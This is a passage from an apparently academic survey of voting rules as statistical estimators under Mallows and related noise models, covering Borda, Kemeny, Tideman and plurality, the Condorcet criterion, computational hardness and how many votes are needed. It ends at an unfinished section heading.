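This guarantee is extremely conservative. With 60 voters and three alternatives, it applies only when phi is within 2^(-180) of 1, a gap of less than 10^(-54). In Young's example, however, b already leads when phi is 0.8. In simulations by Procaccia and colleagues, the Borda count also comes very close to the optimal rule at less extreme noise levels.

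If several alternatives tie for the highest Borda score, the theorem does not determine which of them is most likely to be the best. It guarantees only that the differences between their probabilities of being the best become negligible as phi approaches 1.

The same approach works for goals between picking one alternative and recovering the whole ranking. EteRNA's biochemists, for example, need a shortlist of designs that is likely to include the true best. The optimal shortlist of k designs contains the k that are individually most likely to be the best. At high noise, these are k designs with the highest Borda scores, and they are also the set most likely to be the true top k.

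If the order within the shortlist matters too, the best list at high noise, when voters are barely better than chance, maximises the sum of its members' Borda scores minus the number of votes that contradict its internal order. This gives the Borda winner when k is 1 and the Kemeny ranking when k is m. In Young's example, the best single choice at high noise is b, with 66 points, but the best ordered pair is c followed by b, which scores 62 + 66 - 29 = 99, against 97 for b followed by c.

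### Low noise: minimax, Kemeny or Tideman

Young also considered the opposite extreme, where p is close to 1, and concluded that the minimax winner is then the most probable best alternative. Elkind and Shah consider this analysis flawed because Young meant to study a true ranking but used calculations that allow the truth to be cyclic. The correct answer depends on whether we assume a true ranking or allow cycles, but it isn't minimax in either case.

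Suppose first that the truth is a ranking. If a ranking contradicts a majority with margin M, its likelihood is phi^M times what it would be if it agreed. When phi is close to 0, even one extra disagreement makes a ranking far less likely, so the total likelihood of the rankings that an alternative heads comes almost entirely from the most likely of them. The most probable best alternative is therefore always at the top of a Kemeny ranking.

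Minimax can fail with four alternatives. Suppose a beats b by 9 votes, b beats c by 7, c beats a by 5, and each of these three beats d by 3. Minimax elects d, whose worst loss is the smallest. But any ranking with d on top contradicts all three of d's losses and at least one majority in the cycle, with margins totaling at least 3 + 3 + 3 + 5 = 14. The ranking abcd contradicts only c's majority over a, with a margin of 5. At p = 0.8, a is about 250,000 times as likely as d to be the true best.

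Elkind and Shah's model allows the truth to contain cycles, as with the cameras compared on three criteria. Each pair of alternatives has a correct order, independent of the other pairs, and each voter judges each pair correctly with probability p. Voters' judgments may form cycles too, so voters never have to start again. The best alternative is the one that is truly better than every rival, but there may be none if the truth contains a cycle.

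In this model, the probability that an alternative is the best is the product of the probabilities that it is truly better than each rival, because the pairs are independent. If it has a margin of M over a rival (negative for a loss), it is truly better than that rival with probability 1/(1 + phi^M). When phi is close to 0, this factor is close to 1 for a win and close to phi^L for a loss by L, so the product is close to phi raised to the sum of the alternative's losing margins. Tideman's simplified Dodgson rule minimises this sum, so any alternative that is most likely to be the best is a winner under Tideman's rule. In the example with four alternatives, the sum is 5 for a and 9 for d, so a still wins.

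The two answers can differ because Kemeny's rule must also put the other alternatives in a consistent order. Its penalty for putting an alternative first is that alternative's Tideman score plus the penalty for ordering the others. If the truth may be cyclic, the others do not need a consistent order, and the second penalty disappears. With only three alternatives, the others are a single pair, which always has a consistent order. Minimax, Kemeny's rule and Tideman's rule then elect the same alternatives, so Young's answer is correct for three alternatives and can be wrong only with four or more.

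Elkind and Shah illustrate the difference with three votes: abcd, dabc and cdba. Alternatives a and d each lose one comparison by a single vote, and they tie under both the Borda count and Tideman's rule. At every noise level, a and d are equally likely to be the best if the truth may be cyclic, but d is more likely if the truth is a ranking. The majorities among a, b and c form a consistent order, so a ranking with d on top can agree with all of them. Those among b, c and d form a cycle, so any ranking with a on top has to contradict at least one of them. In another of their examples, with eight votes, the most probable best alternative at every noise level is c if the truth is a ranking and a if it may be cyclic.

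### A rule for unknown p

Because p is usually unknown, Elkind and Shah propose a rule that returns every alternative that is the most probable best for some p between 1/2 and 1. In Young's example this rule returns b and c. In the 13-voter cycle it returns a and b, since a leads when p is above about 0.558 and b leads below that. Estimating p first would give a single answer more often, but that answer may be wrong if the estimate is. If the votes come from the assumed model, the returned set always includes the most probable best alternative, although the true best may be a different one.

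A set is useful only if it is small. Elkind and Shah measured how many alternatives the rule returns on simulated Mallows votes with 5 or 7 voters, 5 or 7 alternatives and ten noise levels from phi = 0.1 to phi = 1, using 5,000 profiles for each setting. On average, the rule returned fewer than 1.3 alternatives if the truth was assumed to be a ranking, and fewer than 1.2 if it could be cyclic. At every phi below 1, it returned a single alternative more than 80% of the time.

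In most of these small elections, the same alternative was the most probable best for every p, so the choice between the Borda winner and the Kemeny winner could not have depended on p. That alternative is not necessarily the true best, and with seven very noisy votes, its probability of being the best may be low.

With three alternatives, the Tideman and Kemeny winners always coincide, but the Borda winner can differ, as it does in both Young's example and the 13-voter cycle. Elkind and Shah left out these elections because they believed that all three winners always coincide. The mistake doesn't affect their simulations, but elections with three alternatives are a suitable test for the rule.

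### The most probable best and the Condorcet criterion

Kemeny's winner and the alternative most likely to be best are answers to different questions. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014), in *A Statistical Decision-Theoretic Framework for Social Choice*, describe the difference using loss functions, which measure how bad each decision would be for each possible truth. A Bayes-optimal rule chooses the decision with the lowest expected loss, given the votes. The Kemeny ranking is Bayes-optimal if the decision is a ranking and every ranking except the true one is equally bad. If the decision is a single winner, and every winner except the true best is equally bad, the rule chooses the alternative most likely to be best.

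Azari Soufiani and colleagues prove that the Bayes-optimal rules for choosing a winner are not Condorcet-consistent. These rules can even reject an alternative that more than half of the voters rank first. Suppose there are 2k voters, and k+1 of them rank c first while k-1 rank c last. All of them rank b above every alternative other than c, and those other alternatives tie with one another. Then c beats every rival by 2 votes, while b beats every rival except c by 2k votes.

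If k is large, any plausible true ranking has b above all alternatives other than c. If c is the best, b must be second. If b is the best, c could be anywhere below it, and each alternative that c drops below multiplies the likelihood by phi^2. The total likelihood of the rankings with c first is then proportional to 1, and that of the rankings with b first is proportional to phi^2 + phi^4 + phi^6 + ..., with one term for each possible position of c. If phi is above 0.707, which means p is below 0.586, this sum exceeds 1 once there are enough alternatives. The most probable best alternative is then b, even though a majority of votes rank c first.

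This left open whether the rule is Condorcet-consistent at lower noise. Xia shows in *Bayesian Estimators As Voting Rules* (2016) that if the truth is a ranking, the rule that elects the most probable best alternative is Condorcet-consistent exactly when phi + phi^2 + ... + phi^(m-1) is at most 1.

The proof compares rankings headed by some rival b with rankings headed by the Condorcet winner a. Suppose a ranking has b first and a in position i. Moving a to the top takes it past i-1 alternatives, and a beats each of them by at least one vote, so the number of disagreements falls by at least i-1. The m-1 rankings that have b first and differ only in the position of a therefore have a total likelihood of at most phi + phi^2 + ... + phi^(m-1) times that of the ranking produced by moving a to the top. If this sum is at most 1, the rankings headed by a have a greater total likelihood than those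 headed by b. If it is greater than 1, there is a profile in which b is more likely than a to be the best alternative. In that profile, a beats every rival by a single vote, and all the other majorities are very large and form a consistent order.

With three alternatives, the condition requires p to be at least 0.618. The requirement rises to 0.648 with four alternatives and 0.658 with five, and it approaches 2/3 as the number of alternatives grows. So under Mallows noise, Condorcet's claim is correct if voters judge pairs correctly at least two thirds of the time. A Condorcet winner is then the most probable best alternative, however many alternatives or voters there are.

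If the truth may be cyclic, no such level of competence is enough to guarantee the Condorcet criterion. Azari Soufiani and colleagues show that the corresponding rule violates it for every phi, given enough alternatives. A Condorcet winner that beats every rival narrowly is the best alternative only if all of those results are correct, which becomes less likely with each additional rival. A runner-up that loses narrowly to this winner but beats everyone else by a wide margin needs only that one loss to be wrong. Even at p = 0.8, nine alternatives are enough for a violation.

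These violations occur only when a Condorcet winner has narrow margins, which becomes rare under Mallows noise as the number of votes grows. Azari Soufiani and colleagues prove that, as votes accumulate, the probability that Kemeny's rule and both Bayes-optimal rules elect the truly best alternative tends to 1, although some disagreements can persist if the ground truth is cyclic. In their 10,000 simulated Mallows profiles with 100 votes and five alternatives, Kemeny's rule and Tideman's simplified Dodgson rule always elected the same alternative.

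### The cost of computing the answer

Procaccia and colleagues prove that finding the most probable best alternative under the Mallows model is NP-hard, and so is finding the optimal shortlist of any length that leaves out at least one alternative. Azari Soufiani and colleagues strengthen this result. They show that just deciding which of two alternatives is more likely to be the best is at least as hard as any problem that a fast algorithm could solve with a single batch of queries to a solver for NP problems.

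The proof first considers phi below 1/m!. In that case, the best ranking headed by one alternative is more probable than all the rankings headed by another combined, if the other's best ranking has even one more disagreement with the votes. The most probable best alternative is then a Kemeny winner. Copying every vote t times has the same effect as replacing phi with phi^t, so any larger phi can be reduced to this case by choosing t large enough that phi^t is below 1/m!. A fast method for finding the most probable best alternative would therefore find Kemeny winners quickly, and finding Kemeny winners is known to be hard.

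Problems of moderate size are manageable, as they are for Kemeny's rule. The algorithm that builds Kemeny rankings from subsets of the alternatives also works here if it sums likelihoods at each step instead of keeping only the best ranking. For larger problems, Procaccia and colleagues estimated the probabilities by drawing random rankings, with more likely rankings drawn more often.

Allowing the truth to be cyclic makes the problem much easier, because the probability for each alternative is a product with one factor per rival. Elkind and Shah show that their rule for unknown p is also fast to compute in this case. The alternatives' likelihoods are polynomials in phi, so their curves cross only a limited number of times. The algorithm locates the crossings and checks one value of phi between each neighbouring pair. In their simulations, the results were usually close to those for a true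 ranking, especially for the high-noise rules. Tideman's rule was also a good substitute for Kemeny's. On average, the best ranking headed by its winner had less than 0.3% more disagreements than the Kemeny ranking, compared with about 1% for the Borda winner.

At high noise, a single Borda winner is the most probable best alternative, so the problem is easy. If several alternatives tie for the highest Borda score, Elkind and Shah conjecture that finding the most probable best among them is NP-hard, but they could not prove it.

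## Whether a Condorcet-consistent rule can be the best estimator

Kemeny's rule is Condorcet-consistent, and it returns the most likely ranking under Mallows noise. A simple argument, whose main step comes from Conitzer and Sandholm, shows that no Condorcet-consistent rule can be the maximum likelihood estimate of the winner under any noise model with a certain kind of independence. Mallows noise lacks this independence, so the argument does not apply to it.

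### The argument from pooled votes

Suppose all voters draw their votes independently from the same distribution, which depends on which alternative is truly best. If two groups vote, the probability of their pooled votes when w is the best alternative is the product of the probabilities of each group's votes. An alternative that maximises both factors also maximises the product, and any alternative that doesn't maximise both gives a smaller product, provided no vote has probability zero. So if the two groups share any maximum likelihood winners, the pooled vote has exactly those winners, which means that a maximum likelihood rule for the winner satisfies reinforcement.

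Condorcet-consistent rules do not, as an example with 14 votes shows:

| | Votes | a against b | b against c | a against c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 3 abc, 3 bca, 3 cab | 6–3 | 6–3 | 3–6 |
| Group 2 | 3 bac, 2 abc | 2–3 | 5–0 | 5–0 |
| Pooled | All 14 | 8–6 | 11–3 | 8–6 |

In group 1, renaming a as b, b as c and c as a leaves the set of votes unchanged, so a rule that treats the alternatives alike must declare a three-way tie. In group 2, b is the Condorcet winner and wins alone. Since b is the only winner the groups share, reinforcement requires the rule to elect b from the pooled votes. But a beats both rivals in the pooled votes, so a Condorcet-consistent rule elects a.

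A rule that breaks the tie in group 1 by a fixed order fails too. If it elects a there, we can replace group 2 with 3 acb and 2 cab. Then a wins both groups, but c wins the pooled vote. If it elects c, we can replace group 2 with 3 cba and 2 bca. Then c wins both groups, but b wins the pooled vote.

Young proved a more general theorem in 1975, which Conitzer, Rognlie and Xia restate in *Preference Functions That Score Rankings and Maximum Likelihood Estimation*. If a rule for electing winners treats all voters alike and all alternatives alike, and satisfies reinforcement and continuity, then it must be a positional scoring rule, and no positional scoring rule is Condorcet-consistent. Continuity means that an alternative that wins on every profile in a sequence also wins on the profile whose proportions the sequence approaches.

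Conversely, Conitzer and Sandholm show that every positional scoring rule is the maximum likelihood estimator of the winner for some noise model. They make the probability of a vote proportional to 2^s, where s is the number of points the vote gives to the truly best alternative. Multiplying these probabilities adds the exponents, so the alternative with the most points has the highest likelihood. For the Borda count with three alternatives, a voter puts the truly best one first with probability 4/7, second with probability 2/7 and last with probability 1/7. In the 14-vote example, b has 17 Borda points and a has 16, so the votes are twice as probable if b is the best. *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (2023) gives a simpler model for plurality, in which voters name the correct candidate with one probability and each wrong candidate with the same lower probability.

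### Independence given the winner

This argument depends on the independence assumption. Conitzer and Sandholm point out that without it, any rule is a maximum likelihood estimator, because we can choose a noise model in which the voters never jointly produce a profile on which the rule gives the wrong answer. Such a model is implausible, but it shows that the argument needs some restriction on how votes depend on one another.

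Requiring votes to be independent given the winner is a stronger restriction than it looks. If the noise model treats the alternatives alike, the probability of a vote can depend only on where it places the true best, so every order of the other alternatives is equally likely. Under such a model, a voter may be good at picking the best of ten cameras but cannot tell the second best from the worst.

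Under Mallows noise, votes are independent given the whole true ranking but not given the best alternative alone, because voters can also tell the other alternatives apart. Suppose a is known to be the best, and the true rankings abc and acb are equally likely. The first voter then ranks b above c with probability 0.5. If that happens, abc becomes more likely, and at p = 0.6 the probability that the next voter also ranks b above c rises to 0.52. After ten such votes in a row, it is almost 0.6.

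The likelihood of "a is the best" is therefore an average over abc and acb, and the average for the pooled votes is not the product of the averages for the two groups. The most probable best alternative need not satisfy reinforcement, so the argument does not prevent it from being the Condorcet winner. At p = 0.6, the 14-vote example gives these probabilities of being the best:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
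| Group 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Group 2 | 39% | 59% | 1.5% |
| Pooled | 61% | 38% | 1.5% |

Group 1's votes give no reason to prefer any alternative as the best, group 2's votes favour b, and the combined votes favour a. This happens because group 1's votes still contain evidence about the ranking: abc, bca and cab each fit them 3.4 times as well as the other three rankings do. Group 2's votes make it very likely that c is last, which leaves abc and bac as the likely rankings. Group 1's votes favour abc over bac by a factor of 3.4, which outweighs the factor of 1.5 by which group 2's votes favour bac.

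In this example, a is the alternative most likely to be best whenever p is above 0.535. More generally, Xia's condition from the previous section implies that with three alternatives and p at least 0.618, the Condorcet winner, when there is one, is the alternative most likely to be best. So a Condorcet-consistent rule can be the best possible estimator of the truly best alternative, even though it cannot be the maximum likelihood estimator in a model where votes are independent given that alternative.

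### Which ranking rules are maximum likelihood estimates

If the hypothesis is a whole ranking, votes under Mallows noise are independent given the hypothesis, so the pooling argument applies to rankings. If two groups share a most likely ranking, it must also be a most likely ranking for the pooled votes. Kemeny's rule has this property, called reinforcement, because a ranking's disagreement with the pooled votes is the sum of its disagreements with the two groups. Lederer (2024) notes in *Bivariate Scoring Rules* that Kemeny's rule satisfies reinforcement when it returns rankings but not when it returns winners, whereas positional scoring rules satisfy it in both cases. In the 14-vote example, group 1 has the Kemeny rankings abc, bca and cab, and group 2 has bac. The groups share no ranking, so reinforcement for rankings does not determine the pooled result.

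Conitzer and colleagues show that a ranking rule that treats the alternatives alike is a maximum likelihood estimator exactly when each vote gives a fixed number of points to each possible ranking and the ranking with the most points wins. If the rule is a maximum likelihood estimator, the points a vote gives a ranking are the logarithm of that vote's probability when the ranking is the true one, since adding logarithms multiplies probabilities. Conversely, we can turn any such points s into vote probabilities proportional to 2^s. The constant that makes these probabilities add up to 1 is the same for every true ranking, because the points treat the alternatives alike, so it does not affect which ranking is most likely. Kemeny's rule qualifies because each vote gives a ranking one point for each pair of alternatives that both order the same way.

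Instant-runoff voting is a borderline case. As a ranking rule, it places the alternatives in reverse order of elimination. Conitzer and Sandholm gave it a noise model in which a vote is very improbable if it puts the truly worst alternative first. Mistakes that matter only in later rounds must be so much more probable that any number of them count for less than one vote with the worst alternative first. No fixed probabilities can ensure this for an unlimited number of votes, and Conitzer and colleagues prove that instant-runoff voting is a maximum likelihood rule only if the number of votes has an upper limit.

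As a rule for electing a winner, instant-runoff voting fails reinforcement. With 3 cab, 4 abc and 6 bac votes, c is eliminated first and a beats b by 7 to 6. A second group with b and c swapped in every vote also elects a. But when the two groups are pooled, a is eliminated first because it has only 8 first places, while b and c have 9 each.

| Rule | Maximum likelihood for the winner, with votes independent given the winner | Maximum likelihood for the ranking, with votes independent given the ranking |
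|---|---|---|
| Positional scoring rules | Yes | Yes |
| Kemeny | No | Yes |
| Instant-runoff voting | No | Only with a limit on the number of votes |
| Copeland, minimax, ranked pairs | No | No |

Conitzer and Sandholm reject each rule in the last row by finding two groups of voters for which the rule gives the same ranking, but whose pooled vote has a different winner. In their example for minimax, the worst losses of a, b, c and d are 6, 8, 10 and 12 in both groups, so both groups return abcd. When the votes are pooled, the worst losses are 4, 8, 2 and 6, so c wins. This can happen because an alternative's worst loss may be to different rivals in the two groups, and each group's votes can partly cancel the loss in the other.

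Kemeny's rule is thus unusual among Condorcet-consistent rules. Lederer cites a 1978 theorem by Young and Levenglick showing that it is the only ranking rule that treats the alternatives alike, satisfies reinforcement and meets a version of Condorcet consistency for rankings. A rule that is not a maximum likelihood estimate can still be accurate, but under any given noise model of this kind, some other rule returns the true ranking at least as often.

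### Accuracy that rises with distance

The Mallows model assumes that voters find the best and worst alternatives as hard to compare as two neighbours in the true ranking. Drissi-Bakhkhat and Truchon drop this assumption in *Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities* (2004). In their model, a voter correctly orders two alternatives that are k places apart with probability p(k), which is above 1/2 and never falls as k rises.

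To find the most likely ranking, take a ranking that puts x above y, k places apart, and suppose that v of the n voters agree. If the ranking is true, this pair contributes the factor p(k)^v × (1-p(k))^(n-v) to the likelihood. We can rewrite this as (1-p(k))^n × (p(k)/(1-p(k)))^v. Every ranking of m alternatives has the same number of pairs at each distance, namely m-k pairs that are k places apart, so the product of the first parts is the same for all rankings. Only the second parts matter. Taking logarithms, the most likely ranking is the one with the highest total of L(k) × v over all pairs, where

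L(k) = ln(p(k)/(1-p(k)))

is the logarithm of the odds that a voter is right. Each agreeing vote therefore counts in proportion to these log-odds. If p(k) is constant, all votes count equally and the result is Kemeny's rule. (Discarding cyclic votes doesn't change the estimator, since it divides the probability of every vote by a constant that is the same for all true rankings.)

In Young's example with 60 voters, c is the Condorcet winner, with two wins by 31 to 29, while b beats a by 37 to 23. Suppose voters are right with probability 0.60 about neighbours and 0.65 about alternatives two places apart. The weights are then L(1) = 0.405 and L(2) = 0.619:

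| Ranking | Votes agreeing about the two neighbouring pairs | Votes agreeing about first and last | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| bca | 29 + 31 = 60 | 37 | 47.2 |
| cba | 31 + 37 = 68 | 31 | 46.8 |
| bac | 37 + 29 = 66 | 29 | 44.7 |

The other three rankings have totals below 42. The most likely ranking is bca, which is 1.6 times as likely as the Kemeny ranking cba, so the Condorcet winner, c, falls to second place. Alternative b is also the most likely to be best, with a probability of 63% against 37% for c. When accuracy was 0.60 for every pair, c was the most likely to be best, with a probability of 61%.

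This is because cba puts c and a at opposite ends. If voters are better at comparing alternatives that are far apart, a vote as close as 31–29 between the best and the worst is a little surprising. Under bca, b and a are at the ends, and their 37–23 result is close to the 39–21 we would expect.

Multiplying all the votes by ten doesn't restore c to first place, because it multiplies every total by ten. The conflict in the previous section between the most likely ranking and the most probable best disappeared with more votes in the same proportions, but this one persists. (Whether large electorates are likely to produce such proportions is a separate matter, which a later section takes up.)

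Drissi-Bakhkhat and Truchon work out the case of three alternatives in full, for log-odds that rise by a fixed step with each extra place. Let abc be the only Kemeny ranking. What can happen depends on which pairwise count is the largest:

| Largest count | Most likely ranking | Most probable best |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who put a above c | abc | a |
| Voters who put a above b | abc or acb | a |
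| Voters who put b above c | abc or bac | a or b |

The Kemeny winner can therefore lose first place only if the largest count is the runner-up's against the last-place alternative. This is the case in Young's example and in the 13-voter cycle, where b beats c by 11 to 2. If accuracy is 0.60 for neighbouring alternatives, b takes first place in the 13-voter cycle once accuracy for alternatives two places apart exceeds 0.657.

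They also find that the top alternative in the most likely ranking is more often the one most likely to be best when accuracy rises faster with distance. They could not prove this in general, but it held numerically in every case of the third type with 3 to 12 voters.

The estimator becomes the Borda ranking if the log-odds are proportional to distance, so that L(2) is twice L(1), L(3) is three times L(1), and so on. A vote for x over y then counts once for each place that x stands above y in the ranking being evaluated. The total over all pairs is a constant plus the sum of each alternative's Borda score times the number of alternatives ranked below it. This total is largest when the alternatives are ranked by Borda score. Kemeny and Borda are therefore both maximum likelihood rankings in the same family of noise models, Kemeny when the log-odds don't depend on distance and Borda when they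 are proportional to it. If a voter is right about neighbours with probability 0.60, the Borda model implies an accuracy of 0.69 for alternatives two places apart and 0.77 for those three apart.

### Choosing a rule when the noise is unknown

If we knew p(1), p(2) and so on, we could use the estimator that fits them, but the votes may be our only evidence. In Young's example, with accuracy 0.60 for neighbours, c keeps first place only if accuracy for alternatives two places apart is below 0.632. A proportion estimated from 60 votes has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so we can't tell from the votes whether that accuracy is above or below 0.632. Kemeny's rule doesn't require this estimate, but it gives the most likely ranking only if accuracy doesn't vary much with distance.

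Testing the rules on the votes themselves avoids the need to choose a noise model. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* proposes splitting the voters at random into two groups, applying each rule to both, and choosing the rule whose two rankings disagree least on average over such splits. On simulated votes from known noise models, this method picked the maximum likelihood rule when it was among the rules tested. With real votes, agreement between the two groups shows only that a result is repeatable. If all voters have seen the same misleading evidence, both groups will tend to make the same mistake.

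A different reason to prefer Kemeny's rule is that its results are less sensitive to which alternatives are on the ballot. Young called this property local stability. A ranking rule is locally stable if, whenever some alternatives stand next to each other in its result, it puts them in the same order when applied to those alternatives alone. (According to Lederer, other papers call this "pairwise consistency" or "local independence of irrelevant alternatives".)

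Kemeny's rule is locally stable because reordering a block of neighbouring alternatives affects only the comparisons inside the block. If another order of the block had fewer disagreements with the votes, using it in the full ranking would reduce the total number of disagreements, which a Kemeny ranking already minimizes. Suppose new alternatives enter and each loses to every existing alternative. By Truchon's result on groups, Kemeny's rule ranks all the new alternatives below the existing ones. The existing alternatives then form a block at the top, and local stability keeps them in their old order, apart from ties, so adding such alternatives can't change the winner.

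Under the Borda count, adding a losing alternative can change which of the others wins. In the earlier profile of 11 votes (4 abc, 2 bac, 3 bca, 2 cab), a beats b by 6 votes to 5, so Borda elects a if those two are the only alternatives. With c on the ballot, b beats a by 14 points to 12, even though c loses to both a and b head to head.

The distance-based estimator isn't locally stable either. Drissi-Bakhkhat and Truchon give an example with nine voters in which a beats b, c and d by 5 to 4 each, b beats c by 5 to 4 and d by 7 to 2, and c beats d by 6 to 3. If accuracy is 0.60 for neighbours, 0.77 for alternatives two places apart and 0.84 for those three places apart, the most likely ranking is bacd. Without d, it is abc. Alternative d has no chance of being first, but including it reverses the order of a and b because more voters rank b above d than rank a above d.

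This is not necessarily a fault in an estimator, because if the noise model is correct, the votes about d contain evidence about a and b, and a locally stable rule ignores some of it. But the number of places between two alternatives depends on what else is on the list. Suppose a and b are neighbours, voters compare them correctly with probability 0.60, and someone enters nine near-copies that fall between them. Now that they are ten places apart, the noise model behind the Borda ranking implies that voters compare them correctly with probability 0.98, even though the extra entries have not made a and b easier to tell apart. Kemeny's rule gives every comparison the same weight however long the list is.

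Lederer shows that Kemeny's rule and the positional scoring rules both belong to a family in which each vote gives points to a pair of alternatives depending on their positions in that vote. Kemeny's rule is the only member of this family in which the ranking of a set of alternatives depends only on votes about that set. Positional scoring rules can keep their rankings stable when an alternative becomes unavailable, but only by continuing to count that alternative's positions in the votes.

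### Saari's case for Borda and Risse's reply

The mathematician Donald Saari has argued that the Borda count is the right way to combine rankings, and Saari (1999) concludes that the Condorcet winner is a seriously flawed standard. In *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet*, the philosopher Risse (2005) defends Kemeny's rule against these arguments but doesn't think it is the only reasonable rule.

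As Risse presents it, Saari's case for the Borda count starts from groups of votes that should cancel out. Two voters with opposite rankings, such as abc and cba, should make no difference to the result. Both Borda and Kemeny satisfy this requirement. Saari adds that three votes like abc, bca and cab should also cancel, because they put each alternative once in each position and so favour none. This second requirement rules out Kemeny's rule and leads to the Borda count. Group 1 in the 14-vote example consists of three such triplets. Removing them leaves only group 2, and b wins.

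Risse replies that the triplet is neutral about positions but not about pairs. Removing abc, bca and cab takes away two votes for a over b and only one for b over a, and the same imbalance affects the other two pairs. Someone who wants to know how highly each alternative stands in the voters' rankings has a reason to discard those votes, but someone who wants to know how well pairwise comparisons support each ranking does not. Risse therefore thinks that only people who already share the purpose the Borda count serves have a reason to accept Saari's requirement.

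Saari also objects that pairwise counts lose the information that voters are rational. The votes abc, bca and cab give the same pairwise counts as the votes abc and cba plus a voter who prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. In the second case, the two opposite votes cancel and only the cyclic voter remains. Saari concludes that majority methods treat the triplet as though irrational voters had cast it. Risse answers that there are no such voters if every voter submits a ranking, and that the Borda count is undefined if some voters have cyclic preferences.

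In his reply, *Which is better*, Saari (2006) points out that the Borda count is still defined there, because an alternative's Borda score is the sum of its pairwise votes, and a cyclic voter then contributes a tie. This answers Risse but also weakens the original objection. The two rules use the same pairwise counts and weigh them differently, so the Borda count cannot distinguish the triplet from the group with a cyclic voter either.

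Saari's complaint that Kemeny's rule is unstable is harder to assess. With 17,000 voters, two rankings may tie, and one more vote can then move an alternative from first place to last. Risse regards this as a normal feature of majority decisions, where a single vote can always break a tie. It matters little for estimation, because the votes support tied rankings equally, and any method that must return one of them will be sensitive to the next vote.

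Risse concludes that both rules are reasonable and that neither side has an argument that should convince the other. This is plausible if voting is a search for a compromise. If there is a true ranking, though, whether the triplet should cancel depends on the noise. The weighted votes in group 1 add up to 12L(1) + 3L(2) for abc, bca and cab, and 6L(1) + 6L(2) for the other three rankings. These are equal only if L(2) is exactly twice L(1), which is the noise model for Borda. If accuracy rises more slowly with distance than in that model, the triplets are evidence for abc, bca and cab, and cancelling them discards that evidence. If it rises faster, they are evidence for the other three. In the pooled 14 votes, with accuracy 0.60 for neighbours, the most likely ranking puts the Condorcet winner a first if accuracy at two places is below 0.663, and b first if it is higher.

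## How many votes are needed when every pair is equally hard

Under Mallows noise, the choice of rule matters less as votes accumulate, because most rules converge to the right answer. The number of votes they need depends on the rule and on whether the goal is to recover the whole true ranking or only its top alternative.

### Enough votes for the whole ranking

Caragiannis and colleagues prove that every pairwise-majority consistent rule needs only O(log(m/ε)) votes to recover the whole true ranking with error probability at most ε. They show that with this many votes, all the pairwise majorities are probably correct. When they are, the majority order is the true ranking, so the rule must return it.

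Suppose that a is truly better than b. Swapping the two in any vote that puts a above b makes that pair wrong, and the swap can't correct more errors than it creates among the alternatives in between. The new vote therefore has at least one more disagreement with the true ranking, which makes it at most phi times as probable as the original. This holds for every such vote, so b is above a at most phi times as often as a is above b. A voter thus orders the pair correctly with probability at least 1/(1+phi), which is p.

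Now score each vote +1 if it puts a above b and -1 if it does not. The average score is at least delta = 2p-1. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sum of independent bounded quantities is likely to fall below its expected value. For n scores between -1 and 1, it shows that the total is zero or less with probability at most exp(-n delta^2/2). There are fewer than m^2/2 pairs, so the probability that any majority is wrong or tied is less than (m^2/2) × exp(-n delta^2/2). This is at most ε when

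n ≥ (2/delta^2) × ln(m^2/(2ε)).

With ten alternatives, p = 0.6 and a 5% chance of error, delta is 0.2 and the formula gives 50 × ln(1000), or about 345 votes. A hundred alternatives would need about 576, since each tenfold increase in m adds only 230 votes. More noise increases the number much more. With ten alternatives, the formula gives about 1,380 votes at p = 0.55 and about 34,500 at p = 0.51, because halving delta quadruples the number.

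The published proof has a more favourable constant because it uses exp(-2n delta^2), which is Hoeffding's bound for quantities with a range of 1, although these scores have a range of 2. That bound would give 95 votes in the first example, which is too few. With 95 votes, the probability of at least one wrong majority among five separate pairs of neighbours in the true ranking (first and second, third and fourth, and so on) is above 11%. This is because swapping two neighbours changes the number of disagreements by exactly one, whatever the rest of the vote looks like, so a voter's judgements on the five pairs are independent and each is right with probability 0.6. Using the correct range multiplies the number of votes by about four but leaves the order of growth unchanged.

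### How much better another rule could do

Under any rule, the number of votes needed to recover the true ranking with high probability grows at least logarithmically with the number of alternatives, m. Caragiannis and colleagues prove this by considering the m-1 rankings that differ from the true one by a single swap of adjacent alternatives. Any set of n votes is at least phi^n times as probable under the true ranking as under any one of these. If a rule returns each of these rankings with probability at least 1-ε when that ranking is the true one, then it must also return one of them by mistake, when the original ranking is true, with probability at least (m-1)(1-ε) × phi^n. To keep this error below ε, n must grow at least as fast as log(m/ε).

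By this argument, the example needs at least 13 votes, which is far below 345. Calculating the binomial probabilities directly narrows the gap. Adding up the chances of a wrong majority over all 45 pairs shows that about 160 votes are enough for any pairwise-majority consistent rule. For a lower limit, suppose we knew the true ranking except for the order within the five separate pairs of neighbours. The best guess would then be the majority on each pair, and all five majorities are right with probability 95% only if there are at least about 130 votes. So in this example, switching from a pairwise-majority consistent rule to the best possible rule would save at most about a fifth of the votes.

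Caragiannis and colleagues show that no rule needs fewer votes to recover the true ranking than Kemeny's rule with ties broken at random, for any number of alternatives and any ε. For each possible set of votes, Kemeny's rule returns a ranking under which those votes are most probable, so it has the highest total accuracy across all m! possible true rankings. It is also equally accurate for each of them, because neither the rule nor the noise model favours any alternative. Any other rule therefore does no better than Kemeny's on at least one true ranking. The argument depends on Kemeny's rule being equally accurate for every true ranking, since the paper also gives a noise model in which the maximum likelihood rule does not need the fewest votes.

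### Plurality and the bottom of the ranking

Plurality does far worse at recovering the whole ranking. Caragiannis and colleagues show that a vote puts the i-th best alternative first with probability proportional to phi^(i-1). At p = 0.6 with ten alternatives, the best comes first in 34% of votes and the second best in 23%, but the ninth comes first in 1.3% and the tenth in 0.9%. By a normal approximation, it takes about 3,000 votes just to order those last two correctly with probability 95%.

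The number of votes plurality needs grows exponentially with m, because plurality counts only first places and votes that put either of the last two alternatives first become exponentially rare. For an error of at most 25%, plurality needs at least 1/(8 × phi^(m-2)) votes. With 50 alternatives at p = 0.6, that is about 35 million, whereas the formula for pairwise-majority consistent rules gives about 506 votes for an error of 5%.

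Other positional scoring rules can avoid this problem if they distinguish every position. For the Borda count, the paper's upper bound on the number of votes grows as m^2 × log(m/ε). Borda probably needs far fewer, because the proof allows for votes that put two alternatives adjacent in the true ranking at opposite ends, and such votes are exponentially rare under Mallows noise.

### Votes needed to find only the true best

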